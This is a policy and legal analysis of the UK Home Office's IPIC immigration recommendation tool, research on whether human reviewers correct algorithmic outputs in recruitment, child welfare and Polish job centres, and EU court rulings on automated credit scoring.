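The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case staff should take up next and what action to consider. Staff can reject its recommendations, whereas Australia's aged care assessors cannot change their algorithm's result. The campaign group Privacy International argues that IPIC's design pushes staff towards accepting its recommendations. The Home Office replies that a person reviews each one.

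### From a rule to a recommendation

The Home Office holds IPIC's decision logic itself. It confirmed in 2023 that it had developed the tool's "business rules" internally, according to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy and information regulator. The Home Office's answer covered only the rules, so an outside company may still have supplied the software that runs them.

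Each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions and recommends a next step for those who remain. A hypothetical rule might select people whose asylum claims have failed, who have no pending appeal and hold a valid passport, and recommend that staff consider arranging their return. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and IPIC lists the results in order. Once a year, the Home Office checks a random sample of data from a rule or feature.

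The International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* calls IPIC "AI-powered" and says it manages the cases of roughly 41,000 people facing possible removal. But the Home Office says the tool "is not trained", which would mean it doesn't use machine learning. If so, every recommendation has a definite reason that the department could state, unlike a score from a trained model.

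IPIC uses many kinds of personal data. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* lists health information, vulnerabilities, ethnic origin, criminal convictions, detention details and "associations data", which links people to others who have been in contact with the criminal justice system. The group's earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*, adds data from the GPS tags that some migrants must wear while on bail. IPIC's recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other departments.

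### Accepting and rejecting

The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for staff who manage people required to report to the authorities, shows the process screen by screen. An official chooses a region, a type of action and a range of reporting dates, and can also filter by nationality or reporting centre. IPIC then lists the recommended cases, and the official works down from the top. Opening a case shows the person's name, date of birth, nationality, gender and reference numbers. Other tabs show more data, including vulnerability.

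The guide requires officials to also read the case in the Home Office's main casework systems, especially the notes, before they decide. They can then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. They accept by selecting "accept" and confirming, but to reject they must tick at least one reason from a list.

When officials reject the tool's recommendation, the guide requires a written explanation only if they tick "reason not listed". For the other reasons, it calls written detail "desirable", and the box on the screen is marked optional. Privacy International wrote that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, which is broadly right but makes rejecting sound harder than it is.

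The rule discourages officials from rejecting recommendations mainly by exposing them to scrutiny, since entering a rejection takes little extra time. Suppose an official handles 30 recommendations in a day, reading both sets of records takes ten minutes per case, and a rejection takes fifteen seconds longer to enter than an acceptance. Rejecting all 30 would add less than eight minutes, while skipping the reading would save five hours. An official who rejects a recommendation must choose a reason that a manager could later question. Careless acceptances are hard to detect because an official who accepts without reading leaves the same record as one who accepts after careful review.

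Accepting a recommendation also takes work, which Privacy International leaves out of its argument. The official must still book the action in the main casework system, and nothing happens to the migrant until then. An official with a large backlog might prefer to reject a case or put it on hold. Asking officials why they reject recommendations is also useful, because their answers can reveal a faulty rule. The Home Office could keep that benefit and remove the imbalance by also asking officials who accept a recommendation to name the fact in the notes that supports the action.

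Privacy International also found that officials have longer to change their decision after rejecting one of the tool's recommendations than after accepting one. This may be because an accepted action can soon be under way. But wrongly accepting a recommendation usually harms the migrant more than wrongly rejecting one.

### A year of requests

The guide became public only after a long dispute. The ICO notice sets out the history of a request made on 18 October 2023:

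- **3 November 2023:** The Home Office releases a redacted data protection impact assessment and answers some questions, but refuses to provide training materials or show what caseworkers see.
- **20 March 2024:** After an internal review, which it completes late, it maintains the refusal.
- **1 May 2024:** The requester complains to the ICO, which later issues a formal notice to obtain the department's response and the withheld documents.
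- **1 October 2024:** The Home Office releases redacted user guides and more of the impact assessment.
- **11 November 2024:** The ICO rules that the remaining redactions are lawful.

Unlike the New South Wales housing department, which did not hold its vendor's algorithm, the Home Office held everything the requester wanted. It withheld information under an exemption for material whose release would be likely to prejudice immigration controls. It argued that people who knew how it filters and ranks cases could keep their own cases near the bottom. The withheld material includes some of the factors that officials weigh, such as barriers to taking action against a person.

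The requester replied that to manipulate a tool, a person would need to know not only what it recommends but also how much weight each factor carries, and be able to change those factors. This is a good argument for disclosing the types of action that IPIC recommends. It is weaker for the ranking criteria, because people can control some of the factors, such as whether they miss an appointment or lodge another application, though not where they were born. The ICO read the withheld passages in full and sided with the Home Office on all of them. It did not publish examples of the harm, because describing them would have revealed the withheld information.

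The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office told the ICO that staff do not use it in decisions to grant bail, set bail conditions or order removal, and that it only identifies which case to progress. Privacy International found that the training materials mention bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit. Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC selects someone for a review of their bail conditions and an official then decides the conditions. Selection would still affect that person, who might otherwise have had no review that month.

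### Testing the claim of human review

The Home Office says a person reviews every recommendation where it makes a decision affecting an irregular migrant. It told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. The guide supports part of this, since officials clearly have the authority to reject recommendations and access to more information than IPIC gives them, but it can't show what officials do in practice.

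The simplest figure to publish would be the share of recommendations that staff reject, broken down by rule, office and nationality. The guide has a lesson on "MI reports", presumably management information, so the department may already count rejections. Nationality deserves particular attention because the Home Office withdrew an earlier algorithm for sorting visa applications in 2020, under threat of litigation, after critics said it discriminated between nationalities.

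A low rejection rate, such as 2 per cent, could mean that the rules are excellent or that officials are not reading the files. To find out which, the Home Office could ask experienced caseworkers to decide a random sample of the cases without knowing what IPIC recommended or what the first official decided.

Suppose they examine 1,000 cases and conclude that 100 of the recommendations were wrong. The first officials had rejected 60 recommendations, including 50 of the wrong ones. Human review would then have caught half of the errors and cut the error rate among accepted recommendations from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, but the officials would also have rejected ten correct recommendations. The department could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every case even if the officials had caught only three of the 100 errors.

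Computer logs would also help, because they could show how long an official had a case open before accepting the tool's recommendation, and whether the official had opened the notes in the main casework system.

### "Meaningful human involvement"

The quality of the review also has legal consequences. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's version of the EU's data protection regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. They apply to "significant" decisions, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone.

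Under the old article, an organisation could make such a decision solely by automated means only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented. The new articles generally permit it if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule, close to the old one, still applies to decisions based even partly on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Privacy International says IPIC uses both, so the Home Office might not benefit much from the relaxation.

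A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, and it lets ministers make regulations about what kinds of involvement count. It has no checklist for reviewers, but the ICO's guidance on AI, first written under the old law, requires them to take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and consider all the available information.

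As written, the IPIC guide meets much of this standard. Officials are meaningfully involved if they read the notes and can reject the recommendation, but probably not if they confirm thirty cases in ten minutes. Whether the tool's use is lawful could therefore depend on the office and its workload, so acceptance figures and logs are also valuable as legal evidence.

The Home Office also says that IPIC involves no profiling. Its point about training does not settle this, because fixed rules can also profile people. The UK GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or movements. A rule that ranks people by the harm they might cause evaluates a great deal about them, though one that checks for a valid passport may evaluate very little. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description in 2024 when deciding a freedom of information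 case, but it did not rule on data protection law.

It is also debatable which decision the test should apply to. The Home Office treats the official's later action as the decision and IPIC's ranking as preparation for it. The EU's highest court has held that a score can itself be a decision when others rely on it heavily, though its recent rulings do not bind British courts.

### The complaint to the ICO

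On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses in its quarterly reviews of migrants' GPS tags. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises the grounds, which include a lack of information for the people affected, an unclear legal basis, an inadequate impact assessment, and human review so weak that some decisions may be solely automated. The group made the last claim under the old Article 22.

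Privacy International's case on human review is stronger for the tagging tool. This tool can generate a "harm score" that sets the minimum time someone must wear an ankle tag before switching to a device they carry. An official can accept or reject the tool's recommendation on whether the person should keep the tag, but Privacy International says the score determines the minimum time automatically. If so, the official has no comparable opportunity to correct that time. The Home Office made no separate impact assessment for this tool and relied on the one for IPIC.

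Privacy International wants the ICO to issue an enforcement notice, a binding order, to stop the Home Office from processing data through either tool. At the least, it expects the ICO to make the department bring both tools within the law. It has not reported a ruling on its page about the complaint. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), still listed IPIC in October 2026 among the systems the Home Office was trialling or using.

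Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that critics had threatened the ICO with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints. But Privacy International has succeeded against the Home Office before, when the ICO and two courts ruled against the department's policy of tagging migrants.

In a recent case about another Home Office system, the ICO issued a reprimand, which is a formal public criticism, rather than an order. The department had replaced its border watch list system with one called Helios in October 2024. Staff could no longer correct wrong records themselves and had no dedicated way to report them to those who could. In the first ten days, they sent 87 correction requests to a team that no longer had the power to act on them. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information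 failings at UK border* (2026), inaccurate information led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. The ICO issued the reprimand more than two years after the launch.

Helios is also relevant to IPIC because errors in the records limit how accurate a reviewer can be. Privacy International says that thousands of migrants' files have contained the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If IPIC took its data from the casework system, even a careful official who checks one against the other will find the same mistake in both.

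### What a register entry would show

The UK has an algorithm register, built on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments are expected to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. Each record follows a template, and for IPIC most of the answers now available came from freedom of information requests:

| Question in the template | What is public about IPIC |
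|---|---|
| Who owns and supplies the tool? | The Home Office developed the rules; it has not said who supplied the software |
| How does it affect the decision? | It recommends an action, which an official accepts, rejects or puts on hold |
| What does the official see? | Redacted screens in the user guides |
| How widely is it used? | Roughly 41,000 people, according to the International Bar Association |
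| What data does it use? | Broad categories, but not all the factors in the rules |
| What are the risks? | A redacted impact assessment |
| How can people appeal? | Migrants receive no notice that IPIC was involved, according to Privacy International |

A record like this would have spared the requester much of the year's wait. A migrant's lawyer could also use it to ask whether IPIC had selected their client and to request the data behind the recommendation. The ICO pointed out in its 2024 notice that anyone may ask for the information held about them.

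The register would probably not reveal the ranking criteria. Its exemptions broadly follow those in freedom of information law, so the Home Office could give the same reason for omitting the criteria. The template also has a field where departments describe human review, but they are not asked to measure it. The Home Office could accurately write that an official considers every recommendation, without disclosing how many the officials reject.

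## Experiments on whether reviewers correct the software

People who review software's recommendations, as Home Office staff do with IPIC, can make the results better or worse. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but also wrongly changes 45 (5 per cent) of the 900 correct outputs. The 70 errors the reviewer missed and the 45 new ones make 115, which is 15 more than without review. An agency that counted only the 30 corrections would think its review was reducing errors.

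### When review reduces errors

Three quantities determine the result: the share of outputs that are wrong before review (*e*), the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects (*c*), and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes (*f*). After review, the share of wrong outcomes is

*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly changes a share *f* of its correct outputs. Review reduces the error rate only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*), which means the reviewer corrects more cases than they wrongly change. If the software is right nine times out of ten, it produces nine correct outputs for every error, so *c* has to be more than nine times *f*.

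| Software errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer must catch if they spoil 1% of correct outputs | If they spoil 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | More than 2.3% | More than 11.7% |
| 100 | More than 9% | More than 45% |
| 50 | More than 19% | More than 95% |
| 10 | More than 99% | Impossible |

Almost any review helps when the software is very bad. Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed 85 per cent of the re-examined fraud findings that its computer had made alone. If those reversals were all correct, deciding each of these findings by coin toss would have produced fewer errors than the computer did.

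The formula assumes only two possible outcomes, so that changing a wrong one makes it right. An aged care assessor with eight funding levels could replace one wrong level with another. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the 100 original errors were wrongful refusals of a benefit and the 45 new ones were wrongful payments. The review would then be worth having if a wrongful refusal did more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment.

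Automation bias lowers *c*, because reviewers accept wrong outputs. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes, raises *f*. The same reviewer can show both tendencies in different cases, so an experiment must measure both to determine whether review is worthwhile.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct software that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the online experiment, which began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acting as applicants. They simulated work by adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and borrowing by receiving money to invest and deciding how much of the proceeds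 to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do best. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, researchers showed 1,411 human resources and banking professionals 12 pairs of applicants each and asked them to choose whom to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

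Even so, the professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. Those who decided without a model tended to favour women and Germans. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who used them discriminated against women and Italians. Those who used a fair model showed no preference for women but still favoured Germans.

Even when a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. But the generic models consistently pushed choices in the same direction, so even a weak influence on each choice changed who was at a disadvantage overall.

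Most participants would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, and those with a model earned no more than those without one. Measured by earnings, their overrides did more harm than good. However, the test probably overstated the models' accuracy, because the professionals were choosing among the same applicants whose results had trained the models, and the researchers had not kept a separate group for checking accuracy.

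The Joint Research Centre's own summary of EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for reviewers who have no more information than the software. The researchers deliberately gave the models only characteristics that the professionals could also see, so a professional who overrode a model could only weigh the same facts differently. In real work, the professionals might have phoned a referee or read an applicant's letter. In interviews and workshops, 13 participants saw their own value in judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them little chance to do so.

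The interviewees asked for guidance on when to override the software and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. A public official might behave differently, since equal-treatment law binds the agency directly, but the experiment did not include benefit claims or officials deciding them.

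### Advice that fits a stereotype

In public-sector experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias in the first experiment, and the second confirmed this.

Comparing how people respond to advice from an algorithm and from an expert shows whether they defer more to a computer, but they might still follow both too often. If an agency's staff accepted wrong advice from software, that would still be a problem even if they would have accepted the same advice from a colleague.

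The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, occurred with both kinds of adviser.

An average catch rate can hide this pattern. Suppose software makes 50 errors against members of a minority and 50 against everyone else, and reviewers correct 10 of the first 50 and 20 of the second. They have caught 30 per cent of the errors, as in the example at the start, but 40 errors against the minority remain, compared with 30 against everyone else. An agency would notice the difference only if it measured corrections separately for each group.

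These experiments concerned brief judgements about teachers, so they cannot show how often a caseworker with a full file and a legal duty to give reasons would do the same. Participants also saw predictions, not written advice from a language model.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

A fault in a real system produced more encouraging evidence. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

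The tool calculated some of its inputs wrongly, partly because database queries wrongly returned zero. Most scores were still correct or close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those the model should have produced. Their data covered 11,802 referrals and excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

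Workers sent 66 per cent of the cases labelled "mandatory" for investigation, so they overrode about a third of the labels even though each override needed approval. When the label resulted from a miscalculation, they sent only 57 per cent.

Except in the top range, workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

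These figures are hard to fit into the formula. Workers rejected 43 per cent of the mistaken mandatory labels, but they also rejected correct ones. If, for illustration, 20 of every 100 labels had been mistaken, workers would have overridden about 9 of those 20 and 25 of the 80 correct labels. By that count, review would have added more errors than it removed. But a correctly calculated score can still lead to a wrong decision. The model estimated future risk from official records, while the worker also knew what the caller had said, and the county did not expect workers to follow the score every time.

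The results of the investigations are a better test. Social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations in which the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigations in that range. This suggests that the call workers had recognised families who needed help. But nobody investigated the reports they turned down, so the data cannot show how many children they missed.

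The tool may also have improved the workers' choices. The county investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after introducing it, but the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18 to 21 per cent. Something else could have caused the rise, though De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that policy or the types of call changed when the tool was launched.

### What the screeners knew

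The call workers had information that the Joint Research Centre's professionals lacked. They knew what the caller had reported, and they could open the county's records on the family, including criminal history and previous contact with child welfare. The records were correct where the tool had misread them, so a worker could find a history of neglect that the tool had counted as zero. If the records had been wrong, the worker and the tool would probably have made the same mistake, as could happen with the Home Office's immigration files.

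The call screeners had also learned to screen calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether someone hired after August 2016 would have developed the same skill. An agency that introduces a tool while it still has experienced staff might get good results for several years and then see the quality of review fall as those staff leave.

The tool displayed no reasons for its score. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have noticed the fault immediately, since they would have seen a zero beside a family with a long record. They might also have decided that they did not need to open the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible but cannot determine from their data which would have happened, because all the workers used the same display.

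The Australian officers who spoke to job seekers before ruling on providers' reports also had independent information, which Michigan's examiners mostly lacked. Such information seems to matter a great deal, but these agencies differed in many other ways, and nobody has randomly assigned officials to work with or without it.

### Polish clerks who almost never said no

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The software put 2 per cent of unemployed people in the first profile, 65 per cent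 in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

Clerks could refuse the computer's choice, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors. The labour ministry originally intended the tool to be advisory, but it also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way. A clerk who often disagreed with the computer would have worked against that second aim.

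So few overrides could hardly change the overall result. If the software had put 100 of every 1,000 people in the wrong profile, the clerks could have corrected at most 10 of those errors or introduced at most 10 new ones.

The statistics may also miss some of what the clerks did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it. They found that the policy and the way job centres worked both contributed, and that clerks sometimes worked around the system without openly correcting it. For instance, a clerk might have guided an interview towards a different one of the 22 answers. The record would then show that the clerk had accepted the result, although the clerk had in effect changed it.

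Workarounds of this kind can help a particular person, but they make the system harder to check later. An auditor would see almost no disagreement and could take that as evidence that the profiles were right. The ministry would not learn which questions produced poor results.

Clerks in Poland and call workers in Allegheny County both had the formal power to overrule the software. The call workers needed a supervisor's permission to override it in mandatory cases, yet they did so in about a third of them. An agency therefore cannot show that its review is effective just by showing that reviewers are able to reject the software's output.

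### Advice from newer models

The Allegheny tool dates from 2016, the Polish system ended in 2019, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals saw grades from small statistical models in 2023. None of this research shows how officials respond to a language model that writes a fluent summary, gives reasons for its advice and answers questions about it.

Automation bias also occurs with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. People may overlook signs of an error, or assume the system's judgement is better than their own. One possible remedy is to give them a realistic idea of how well the system performs.

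Reviewers can also reject good advice, as the Joint Research Centre's professionals often did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) examines both this algorithm aversion and automation bias, comparing the US Military Academy with the general public. If an agency trained its reviewers only to be more suspicious, they might catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

Reviewers also find it harder to improve on a more accurate model. A fairly good reviewer might catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly change 2 per cent of correct outputs. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, this reviewer reduces them to 58. If the agency replaces the software with a model that makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer leaves 4 of them and adds about 20, for a total of about 24. That is fewer than the 58 left after review of the old software, but more than the 10 the new model would make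 without this reviewer.

Reviewers may behave differently when the software improves. They might learn to trust it and change fewer correct outputs, but they might also stop looking for the rare errors. After a major update, the agency has to measure again how often reviewers change correct outputs and how often they miss errors.

Using a language model can also deprive reviewers of the kind of independent information that helped the call workers in Allegheny County. In the invented case of Joan Pryce, the same model supplied both the medical facts behind the score and the summary that the caseworker used to check it. Only her full medical file would have given the caseworker an independent source.

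### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments have written human review into law without checking that it works. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents, 20 of which restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. An agency can avoid such a restriction by having an official approve every output without really considering it. Other policies ask for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight, but none of those that require meaningful oversight defines it.

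The policies usually expect a meaningful reviewer to be able to override the software, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that these conditions improve decisions:

- People with the power to override often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
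- Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. In one experiment that Green cites, seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its errors.
- Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. People also give more weight to whatever the software emphasises, often without noticing.

Agencies usually adopt software because they expect it to predict better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green points out that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

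He concludes from this that promising human review can make a faulty system acceptable without improving it, if the reviewer cannot catch the errors. When officials and the public worry that a system is inaccurate or unfair, the agency reassures them that a person will check every decision. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to stop it.

Green gives the example of a man in Detroit whom police arrested because of a wrong facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible. They had chosen a system that the chief said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

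Green makes a similar criticism of the Wisconsin court that allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court relied partly on the fact that the defendant would have received the same sentence without the score. But if a score cannot change any sentence, a judge has no reason to look at it, and if it can, the judge's discretion does not remove the danger of a bad score.

### Approval before use

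Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify a high-stakes system before using it. He does not want agencies to remove their reviewers and fully automate their decisions.

The agency would first write a report explaining why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would not use an untrustworthy algorithm for a decision that needs a lot of judgement. If the agency wanted people and software to decide together, it would need evidence that the combination improved decisions and that staff could do the checking it expected of them. Researchers would test this in a laboratory, ideally first with members of the public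 and then with practitioners. The agency would keep monitoring the results after launch.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans and respond to public comments, as they already do when they make regulations. Green admits that getting many people to take part remains difficult.

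### How the argument fares against Allegheny County

The Allegheny result is an exception to Green's claim that people cannot reliably correct algorithms. Green mentions it in a single clause and contrasts it with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. One favourable field study does not outweigh the larger body of research he cites. But much of that research, like the Joint Research Centre's experiment, used simulated tasks, and a reviewer who has only the model's inputs has little chance of finding its mistakes.

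The evidence from Allegheny County also counts against one of his remedies. He argues that people cannot reliably add essential factors that an algorithm ignores, so an agency should change such an algorithm, or abandon it if it cannot be changed. The county's tool did not use what the caller had said, yet the call workers apparently combined that information with the tool's output quite well. His general scheme is more flexible than this remedy, since it would allow a trustworthy algorithm to assist in decisions that need a lot of judgement, as long as research showed a benefit.

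His argument about blame still holds despite the good results, because it does not depend on how many errors reviewers catch. If a call worker had accepted a score that was too low and a child had then been harmed, the county could have blamed the worker for a fault in the tool's database queries. The county did disclose the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues describe such disclosure as unusual.

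Green's tests could err in either direction. Members of the public lack the experience and records that helped the call workers, so an experiment with them might have led the county to reject a review that worked. A test with well-rested clerks and plenty of time might have approved the Polish system, although real clerks were too busy to use their power. Monitoring after launch is therefore at least as important as the laboratory work.

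De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to show workers wrong scores in live cases as an experiment. An agency could instead take closed cases whose correct outcome it has established, add some deliberate errors to the software's output, and have staff review the cases at their normal pace during a training day. It could then count how many errors staff caught and how many correct outputs they wrongly changed. Some staff should also decide the same cases without the software, because a tool that needs a skilled reviewer may not be worth buying if that reviewer does equally well alone. With bought software, the contract would have to let the agency run these tests and repeat them when the vendor changes the model.

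## European court rulings on scores supplied by another company

When an agency's staff accept almost every score they receive, the company that calculates the scores in practice makes most of the decisions. EU law gives people rights against automated decisions, so it matters whether the score or the official's signature counts as the decision. The EU's highest court answered this question in a 2023 case about a German credit bureau, and in 2025 it ruled on what such a company must explain. Both cases concerned private contracts, but the same article of EU law also applies to job centres and tax offices.

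### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. The court treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. It has three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
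- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. An agency will usually need the second exception, because a benefit is not a contract and someone who depends on it is hardly free to refuse consent.

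The GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision and about its likely consequences. The person can claim this information from the controller, which decides why and how to process the data. A data protection authority can also demand information from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

### The bank that could not explain its refusal

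The SCHUFA case (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA compares a person with others who have similar characteristics to calculate the probability that the person will repay. It told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

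The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

If the court had counted only the lender's refusal as a "decision", OQ would have had no right to this explanation from SCHUFA. She might have had a right to one from the lender, but lenders generally do not know how a bureau calculates its scores. The ban and its exceptions would also not have applied to SCHUFA, although its score largely determined who got a loan. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

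The Court of Justice of the European Union read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected people significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA would then need one of the three exceptions to the ban on such decisions, and the Court of Justice left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

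The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly", and German courts have disagreed about what a claimant must prove. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a regional court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive, while higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined the decision in question. Such proof is hard for a customer to obtain, because the bank holds the records showing how often it departs from the score.

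Authorities have nevertheless applied the ruling directly to companies that calculate scores. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating a complainant's score for use in automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

### If an agency buys a fraud score

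The EU court has not ruled on a fraud score that a company sells to a government agency. The example below applies the court's reasoning to an invented case.

If an agency buys fraud scores from 0 to 100 and its staff suspend payments to 97% of the people who score above 80, the score would probably count as the decision. Suspending a benefit has a legal effect, and the staff would be following the score about as closely as the banks followed SCHUFA's. The ruling refers to contracts, but Article 22 also covers other decisions, and the same gap in protection could arise. The argument would be much weaker if staff rejected a third of the high scores after checking the files, or if a high score only led to a request for a payslip.

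SCHUFA was a controller in its own right. A software vendor may instead be the agency's processor, which changes who owes the explanation:

| | Vendor is a separate controller | Vendor is the agency's processor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical arrangement | It scores people from its own database for many customers | It scores claimants for the agency, on the agency's instructions |
| Who needs an exception to the ban for the score | The vendor | The agency |
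| Who must explain the score to the claimant | The vendor | The agency |
| Whom the authority can question | Both | Both |

If the vendor is a processor, the agency is responsible for both the score and the suspension, so the gap that worried the judges does not arise in law. It can still arise in practice if the agency never obtained the scoring method. The agency must then explain a method it does not know, even if its contract gives it no right of access.

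### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, and a court found in 2019 that it had not done so. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, decided that the agency had already provided enough information.

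Dun & Bradstreet had given CK little useful information. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, the opposite of the result that had kept her from getting the contract.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

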